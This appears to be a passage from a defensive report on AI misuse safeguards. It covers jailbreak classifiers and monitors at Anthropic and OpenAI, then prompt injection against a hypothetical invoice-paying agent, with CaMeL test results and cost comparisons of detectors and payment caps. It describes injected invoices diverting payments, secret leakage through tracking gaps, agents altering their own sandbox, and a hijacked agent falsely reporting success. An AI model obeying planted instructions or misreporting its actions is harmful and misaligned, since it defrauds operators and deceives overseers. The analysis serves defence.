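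### Stopping, reviewing and repairing

The controls that can act after a miss differ mainly in whether they come in time for the answer that got through.

| Control | What it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an answer partway | An exchange that a classifier flags while the model is writing | Prevents the user from receiving the rest |
| Offline review | Stored exchanges | Informs later defence, and limits repetition if the developer acts on what it finds |
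| Account enforcement | Accounts with serious or repeated signs of misuse | Limits repetition |
| Bug bounty | Jailbreaks that testers report | Only informs later defence |
| Retraining | Known jailbreaks and variations on them | Limits reuse of similar jailbreaks |

Stopping an answer partway helps only if the dangerous part has not yet appeared. The test on 7,000 exchanges counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the user would already have received something harmful. Cunningham and colleagues note that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

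Offline review can use stronger classifiers because no user is waiting for the result. It can catch a real-time miss only if it covers exchanges that the real-time system did not flag, and Anthropic does not give the share of traffic it reviews. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a related method for monitoring computer use and possible cyber misuse, which summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose a pattern that no single exchange would reveal. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and monitor hacker forums, neither of which requires a classifier flag.

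Account enforcement ranges from warnings to closing the account. It depends largely on earlier detections, but it can still work against a user whose requests sometimes get through. In the invented example, the user who got six answers also triggered 24 flags, which would give the developer good reason to investigate. The user with the universal jailbreak might trigger too few flags to prompt an investigation. A banned user may try to open another account, so Anthropic has separate checks for fraudulent sign-ups.

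The bug bounty is meant to find universal jailbreaks before someone uses them for harm. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each one, depending on its quality and how many questions it worked on. If finding a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Someone could sell a jailbreak instead, so Anthropic pays outside companies to watch black markets.

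A developer that knows about a jailbreak can train the classifier to recognise it. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split into two halves by date. A language model wrote variations on jailbreaks from the earlier half, and the researchers trained a new classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

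Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. A jailbreak that exposes a deeper weakness could take weeks or months to fix. Accounting for the time needed to both find and fix jailbreaks, Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That forecast would still allow up to 73 such days a year. Days without a working jailbreak would interrupt someone who needed continuous advice, but a patient user could save their questions until one was available.

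### OpenAI's two-stage biological monitor

OpenAI's monitor for biological and chemical risk also uses a first stage that takes little compute and a stronger second one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the first stage scans every conversation to identify its topic. If any of its classifiers flags the content as biological or chemical, a second model reasons about which threat category the answer belongs to and blocks it if the risk is high. The monitor also covers cybersecurity.

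Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's screens for subject matter, so a biology student's harmless question should reach OpenAI's second stage, which can clear it. The dangerous miss at OpenAI's first stage is a harmful conversation that the topic classifiers do not flag as biology or chemistry. Using several classifiers, any of which can escalate the conversation, should make such misses rarer.

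For its more capable models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations during higher-risk uses. If they flag an answer, the system pauses it, and the user receives no further text while a separate check decides whether to block or resume the answer. This control, too, works only if the classifiers flag the answer.

OpenAI tested the whole monitor on a mixture of difficult real conversations and synthetic ones.

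| Biological test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 5.2% |

The system card does not define "overall". If a conversation counts as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer, independent errors would give a miss rate of about 1.3% (12.3% × 10.3%). The reported rate is four times as high, which would mean that the monitor is more likely to miss an answer when it has also missed the prompt. OpenAI does not give the number of test cases or a false-positive rate with these figures. It chose difficult cases, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

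OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that found more unrefused requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of harmless ones. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. SecureBio counted vague answers as refusals if they did not really address the request. Some of the difference from OpenAI's 94.8% may reflect disagreement about what a model should refuse, and SecureBio has noted that unrefused answers vary in how dangerous they are.

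The main model's refusals can stop an answer that the monitor would miss. OpenAI tested them with the monitor off, using jailbreaks for severe biological requests. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of the jailbreaks and Astra resisted 98.2%. The attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, so the 10.3% figure does not represent normal use, but it shows how weak refusals can be against attacks aimed at them. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together.

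OpenAI's reasoning about single misses is close to Anthropic's. It worries less about one answer getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Accounts that reach a risk threshold go through a more detailed automated review, and sometimes a person reviews them. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. Astra also has a stricter setting in which it refuses a wider range of biology requests. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest.

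### Excluded risks and trusted users

Anthropic's weapons classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in 2025 Anthropic focused them on the routes to harm it considered most likely. It acknowledged that they protected less well against other approaches to these weapons and against threats that need only a little guidance. Anthropic has separate classifiers for other harms, such as spam and malware.

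Before release, the 2025 classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge, and every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. The other 35.4% of WMDP questions were not all misses, because the test leaves out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not intend these narrowly scoped classifiers to block everything in it.

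OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not radiological or nuclear weapons, so another safeguard, such as the model's training to refuse, would have to stop requests about those. The monitor also allows lower-risk biology, and a user could try to assemble something dangerous from individually permitted answers. Account-level review is more likely to detect this than a check on a single answer.

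Both companies make exceptions for legitimate researchers, who may need answers that the classifiers block. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some customers from the real-time classifiers' restrictions after manually checking each organisation's legitimacy and security. It continued to monitor their use and looked for leaked API keys, because anyone who stole a key would also be exempt. OpenAI's programme for biology researchers permits some higher-risk work, but its monitor still blocks the most dangerous requests, including any from someone using a stolen login.

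## An email and payments agent designed on the assumption that the detector misses

A dangerous answer cannot be taken back once the user has read it, but a payment has to pass through other systems before the money is gone, and any of them can block it. An operator can therefore decide in advance what should happen when the detector misses.

In this hypothetical example, a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices from email and pays them. The agent can search the mailbox, look up suppliers in the company's records, send payments and write emails. A detector scans each email before the agent reads it. One invoice contains planted instructions, the detector gives it a low score, and the agent follows them. Depending on its tools, the agent might pay the attacker, overpay a real supplier, replace a supplier's bank details or email out the company's contracts.

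### Planning for the worst case

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on this situation in December 2025, written by David C, one of its technical directors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep data separate from commands. A language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with few privileges can trick it into using its greater privileges on their behalf.

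He advises developers to reduce both the chance and the impact of an attack, and to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. If the operator can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

If the invoice agent's payment tool is unrestricted, a stranger who controls it could empty the account. For each consequential action, the table lists a control that doesn't use the detector's score.

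| Action | Always-on control | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an account | The payment service accepts only payees that finance staff have registered | Overpay a registered supplier, which is useful to an attacker who is one |
| Set the amount | Payments above $1,000 need a person's approval, and each supplier has a monthly limit | Take smaller sums up to the monthly limit |
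| Add a payee or change bank details | The agent has no tool for this, and an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file | Try to deceive the employee |
| Send an email | The agent can send only a standard receipt to a registered address | Trigger a false receipt |
| Read company data | The agent can read only the invoice mailbox and supplier records | Make the agent misreport what they contain |
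| Release the money | The payment service holds each payment for a day, and staff can cancel it | Hope that nobody notices |

These limits belong in the payment service and the mail server, because a successful injection could override them if they were only instructions to the agent. The agent also must not be able to edit the payee list. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel warns of attacks in which the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. In other attacks he described, an allowlist helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. The payee list has the same weakness as that allowlist if a registered supplier turns dishonest.

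David C also cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can submit an invoice but can't approve it, so after reading an invoice the agent could only queue the payment for an employee to approve. The design in the table is less strict, and the company accepts the loss of whatever a stranger could take within the design's limits.

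The limits can also reveal attacks that the detector missed. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection working, so David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls. If the payment service refuses a transfer to an unregistered account, staff have a reason to read the invoice that led to it, even if the detector gave that invoice a low score.

### Approval, credentials and delay

Since testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, the invoice agent should rarely ask for approval. The payment service should write each approval request and show the payee, account and amount on a screen the agent can't alter. If the agent wrote the request, an injection could make a fraudulent payment look routine.

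The approval should also apply to only one payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, describes a system called SUDP that works this way. The user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. If the agent changed the amount after approval, it would need a new approval.

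The custodian also keeps the bank login away from the agent. As in Claude Cowork, the agent receives only a limited token for each session. Here, the token can only be used to request payments to registered payees. A token for the whole bank account would be much riskier. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the holder is authorised to take.

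The one-day hold gives staff time to find and cancel a fraudulent payment, which is more dependable than trying to recover the money later, when the recipient may have moved it. But as Zhou and Zhang discuss, the conditions under which someone approved an action can change during a delay. If finance staff remove a supplier from the list during the hold, the payment should not go out, so the payment service has to check the list again before it releases the money. If the agent gets no reply from the payment service, it may also send the request again and pay twice, unless the service refuses a second payment for the same invoice.

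### CaMeL on the same invoice

The controls so far apply after the agent has decided what to do. CaMeL limits how far an email can influence that decision. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, which splits the agent between two models. Willison welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

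Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay October's invoices. One model, the planner, receives this request but never reads an email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
for email in find_invoices(month="October"):
    invoice = reader(email, ["supplier", "amount"])
    account = supplier_records(invoice.supplier).account
    send_payment(account, invoice.amount)
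```

A second model, the reader, has no tools and turns each email into a supplier's name and an amount. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, an ordinary function that examines the tool, its arguments and their recorded sources, and then allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm.

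The planted instructions reach only the reader, after the planner has written the program. An instruction to send the company's contracts has no effect, because no step in the program sends contracts anywhere. The attacker can only change the values that the reader returns.

Those values can still do harm, which is why CaMeL tracks them. The amount came from an email, so the interpreter marks it untrusted. The account number came from the company's records, but it was selected using an untrusted name, so a strict tracker would mark it untrusted too. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy for this case that forbids the agent to send money if the recipient or the amount derives from an untrusted source.

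That policy would stop the attack but also every genuine invoice, because the amount always arrives by email. The company would have to write an exception, which might allow an untrusted amount if the payee is registered and the amount matches a purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to pay. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a different system, points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. A hastily written exception could therefore undo the protection.

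The planner also has to know the format of a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, added these formats to the tool descriptions and found this necessary for reasonable performance. The company would do this small job once for each tool.

### A false amount in a permitted payment

Suppose the supplier is owed $600, but the planted text makes the reader return $960. The payee is registered, the amount is below the cap, and the program runs as the planner wrote it. Comparing the figure with the purchase order would expose the change. If there is no purchase order, the company loses $360. A dishonest supplier could get the same result by writing $960 on the invoice, with no injection for a detector to find.

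Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested attacks of this kind on eight defences, though not on CaMeL. The agent, running GPT-4o-mini, had to take a detail such as an account number from a tool output and use it in its next call. Two of the defences, Progent and MELON, stopped almost all attacks meant to make the agent use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed the detail, because the user had requested the tool call itself. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed to below 30%.

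One of the banking tasks in AgentDojo is a harder case. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker replaces the contents with a fraudulent bill. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, consider this beyond what data-flow tracking can solve, because the tracker would have to block every payment based on an untrusted file. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. Yet paying bills from untrusted files is an invoice agent's routine work. CaMeL can keep an invoice from diverting the agent to another task, but the company still needs payee lists, caps and purchase orders to limit how much it can lose to a false invoice.

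Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the bank balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't below the threshold. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that restarts a failed program, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time by causing failures that depend on it.

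### Security and finished work

Three studies ran CaMeL on AgentDojo independently of its developers. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many harmless tasks the agent finished with no attack present. MiMo-v2.5 is a language model from Xiaomi.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policy checks off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
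| Banking, GPT-5.2, policy checks on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policy checks off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policy checks on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, policy checks on | 0 of 105 | 7 of 21 |
| All four AgentDojo applications | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |

The banking figures come from Garby and colleagues, who ran each of 16 tasks three times. These figures count only the attacked runs that finished, so the totals differ. The Slack figures come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), whose own system resisted the same 105 attacks. The last row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which tested an adapted copy of CaMeL's released code.

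No attack succeeded with the policy checks on, but the agent finished fewer than 40% of the clean tasks. In the banking tests, the checks accounted for nearly half of the lost work and stopped very few attacks, since only 5 of 622 had succeeded without them. Most attacks failed without the checks because the planner never read them. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the planner's program would not normally contain. In two of the five successes, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the planner wrote a program that could run any tool the file named.

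The policy checks are more useful than the AgentDojo results suggest. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and most try to make the agent take an extra action. An attacker who knew that the company used CaMeL would try to change the values instead, and only the policy checks examine those.

Several systems from 2026 are designed to recover the lost work. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking has no gaps like those they found in CaMeL. Its programs can "endorse" an untrusted value, which explicitly marks it as acceptable for a sensitive action. Randori finished 36 of the 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its own checks always on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were fraudulent bills in a file whose contents the agent had endorsed. With a different model, removing endorsement lowered the number of finished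 tasks from 36 to 30. In the invoice agent, endorsement would have the same role and the same risk as the exception for purchase orders.

SecureClaw lets the agent decide its next step after each tool output, as ordinary agents do. It finished 59 of the 97 clean tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but some attacks on it succeeded, while none succeeded against CaMeL. *APPA* (2026), which has an author at the software company Archestra, gives a blocked agent approved ways to continue. It reports that agents finished between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. The developers tested their own systems, and APPA's tests used different tasks, so these percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the systems.

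CaMeL checks each tool call only when it is about to happen, so the agent may have paid ten invoices before a policy stops the eleventh. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company could require the program to look up the purchase order before making any payment. If the program breaks this rule, the planner receives an example of how it does so and tries to repair the program.

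The invoice agent would be harder to protect if it had to collect invoices from suppliers' websites by reading the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and uses other models to check what is on the screen, so an operator who chose CaMeL to avoid depending on a detector would depend on one again. Altered pixels got past even the strictest version of these checks, which already raised many false alarms.

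### Two coarser rules

CaMeL requires a new architecture, while two simpler rules only require the operator to list what an agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination he identified in EchoLeak: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises users who connect their own tools to avoid having all three.

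Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. Property C includes payments, which Willison's rule about stolen data does not cover.

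The invoice agent has all three. Removing A would mean reading emails only from trusted senders, which fails if someone takes over a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would leave the agent with nothing to pay with. A third option is to restrict C. In Meta's example, an email assistant keeps A and B but can write only to trusted recipients, or to others after a person has checked the draft. The payee list and the approval limit restrict payments in a similar way, but they don't remove C, so an attacker can still cause small overpayments.

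Fogel called both rules helpful for reducing the damage from an attack but not complete defences. He said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties, although Infosecurity Magazine's report names no study. Suppose the company removes the payment tool, so the agent can only tell an employee what to pay. A planted instruction makes it report a new account number for a supplier, and the employee sends the money there. The agent had only A and B, and the employee supplied C by making the payment.

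The objection is fair, but neither rule is meant to stop every attack. Meta limits its claim to the most severe consequences and says the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answer or mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. It also warns that a person may confirm a request blindly. The rules are most useful early in a design, before anyone has tested a detector, because they can show that an agent needs tighter limits.

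### A better detector or a payment cap

A company with a limited budget might have to choose between improving its detector and adding a cap. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports catch rates of 69.4% for Prompt Guard 2 (86M) and 82.2% for Horizon-Labs at a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo. If 20 of the company's invoices contained injections, on average about 6 would get past the weaker detector (20 × 0.306 = 6.12) and about 4 would get past the better one (20 × 0.178 = 3.56).

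Every other value here is an assumption. Each missed injection makes the agent send one payment of $20,000, or of $1,000 if there is a cap at that amount, and no other control stops it. The expected-harm formula then gives these losses:

| Detector | Injections that pass | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| 69.4% catch rate | 6.12 | $122,400 | $6,120 |
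| 82.2% catch rate | 3.56 | $71,200 | $3,560 |

The better detector reduces the loss by 42%, and the cap reduces it by 95%. With the cap and no detector, the company would lose less than with the better detector and no cap. The cap could also be looser, since any cap below about $11,600, combined with the weaker detector, would save more than switching to the better detector.

This result depends on each injection causing only one payment. If one injection could trigger 20 payments of $1,000, a cap on single payments would save nothing, so the monthly limit for each supplier is essential. The catch rates are also uncertain because they depend on which attacks are tested. On five other AgentDojo attack templates, the two detectors caught 78.8% and 87.9%, and the weaker detector's result changed almost as much as it would have from switching detectors.

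Both controls also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the company receives 1,000 genuine invoices in the same period and the agent reads four tool outputs for each. At a 1% false-positive rate, with independent errors, the detector would hold up 3.9% of the invoices (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 39. The harmless output that is wrongly flagged may have little to do with the payment. For example, PIGuard wrongly flagged a password confirmation in a task that also included paying a bill, so an operator that stops the task after a flag would leave the bill unpaid.

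If 10% of genuine invoices exceed $1,000, the cap would send 100 to an employee, who would need five hours to review them at three minutes each. Raising the cap to $5,000 would save some of that time but could raise the loss with the weaker detector from $6,120 to $30,600. The company can use its records of past invoices to choose a cap between $1,000 and $5,000, which is easier than predicting how an attacker will write.

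### Testing with the detector switched off

Testing the whole system can give a false impression of the controls behind the detector, because few attacks reach them. If the company sends 20 test injections and the better detector catches 16, only four reach the payment service. If none of those four succeeds, the service's true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. With the detector off, all 20 would reach the service, and if none succeeded, the upper limit would fall to 14%. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent.

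The company would run this test on a copy of the system with a simulated bank. It would plant instructions for each harmful action listed in the first table, then check the bank's records, because a hijacked agent may falsely report that nothing went wrong. The detector can score each invoice without blocking any, so the company can calculate how often the payment service fails on attacks the detector would have missed. This is the figure used in the expected-harm formula.

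Model behaviour can hide a weak limit in the same way. If the agent ignores all 20 injections, the payment service has not been tested. Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible. A tester can check the second by using the agent's token to request payments directly, without the model. If the tester can pay an unregistered account, the agent could too, once someone finds an injection it will follow.

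The tests of CaMeL on banking tasks show why it helps to switch off one layer at a time. No attacks succeeded against the full system, but that result alone would not have shown that the planner's isolation stopped most of them. The company should also run its harmless invoices through each version, because a payment service that refused everything would pass every security test.

### The dispute over probabilistic filters

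If a cap saves so much more than a better detector, a company might ask why it needs a detector at all. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect prompt injection. Their vendors often advertise a 95% detection rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. With 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past such a filter.

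Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, applied the argument to Claude Code when Anthropic launched its classifiers. He remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic, and wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also noted that auto mode's default rules allowed the agent to install the software packages a project lists, so they would not have stopped an attack through a compromised package, such as the one that had affected LiteLLM that morning.

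David C is less dismissive of detection and includes it among the ways to make attacks harder. But he distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

One reply is that a detector reduces the number of attacks that reach the other controls. In the example, the cap alone leaves a loss of $20,000, and the weaker detector reduces that by 69%. Employees also see fewer fraudulent requests that they could approve by mistake. Meta similarly recommends several layers because any one of them may fail. Fixed rules fail too, as the link filter in Copilot and the allowlist in Claude Cowork did.

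A detector can also cover actions that a hard limit would make useless. The invoice agent can send only a standard receipt. To discuss a disputed bill with a supplier, the agent would have to write freely, and no fixed rule can separate a helpful explanation from one that gives away another supplier's prices. The company could forbid such emails, have an employee read each one, or accept a classifier that will sometimes miss. The classifier may be good enough for a small supplier's billing questions, but an employee should probably read any email that negotiates a large contract.

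Willison's criticism is strongest when a company loosens a limit because it has a good detector. In the example, switching to the better detector would let the company raise its cap from $1,000 to only about $1,700 without increasing the expected loss.
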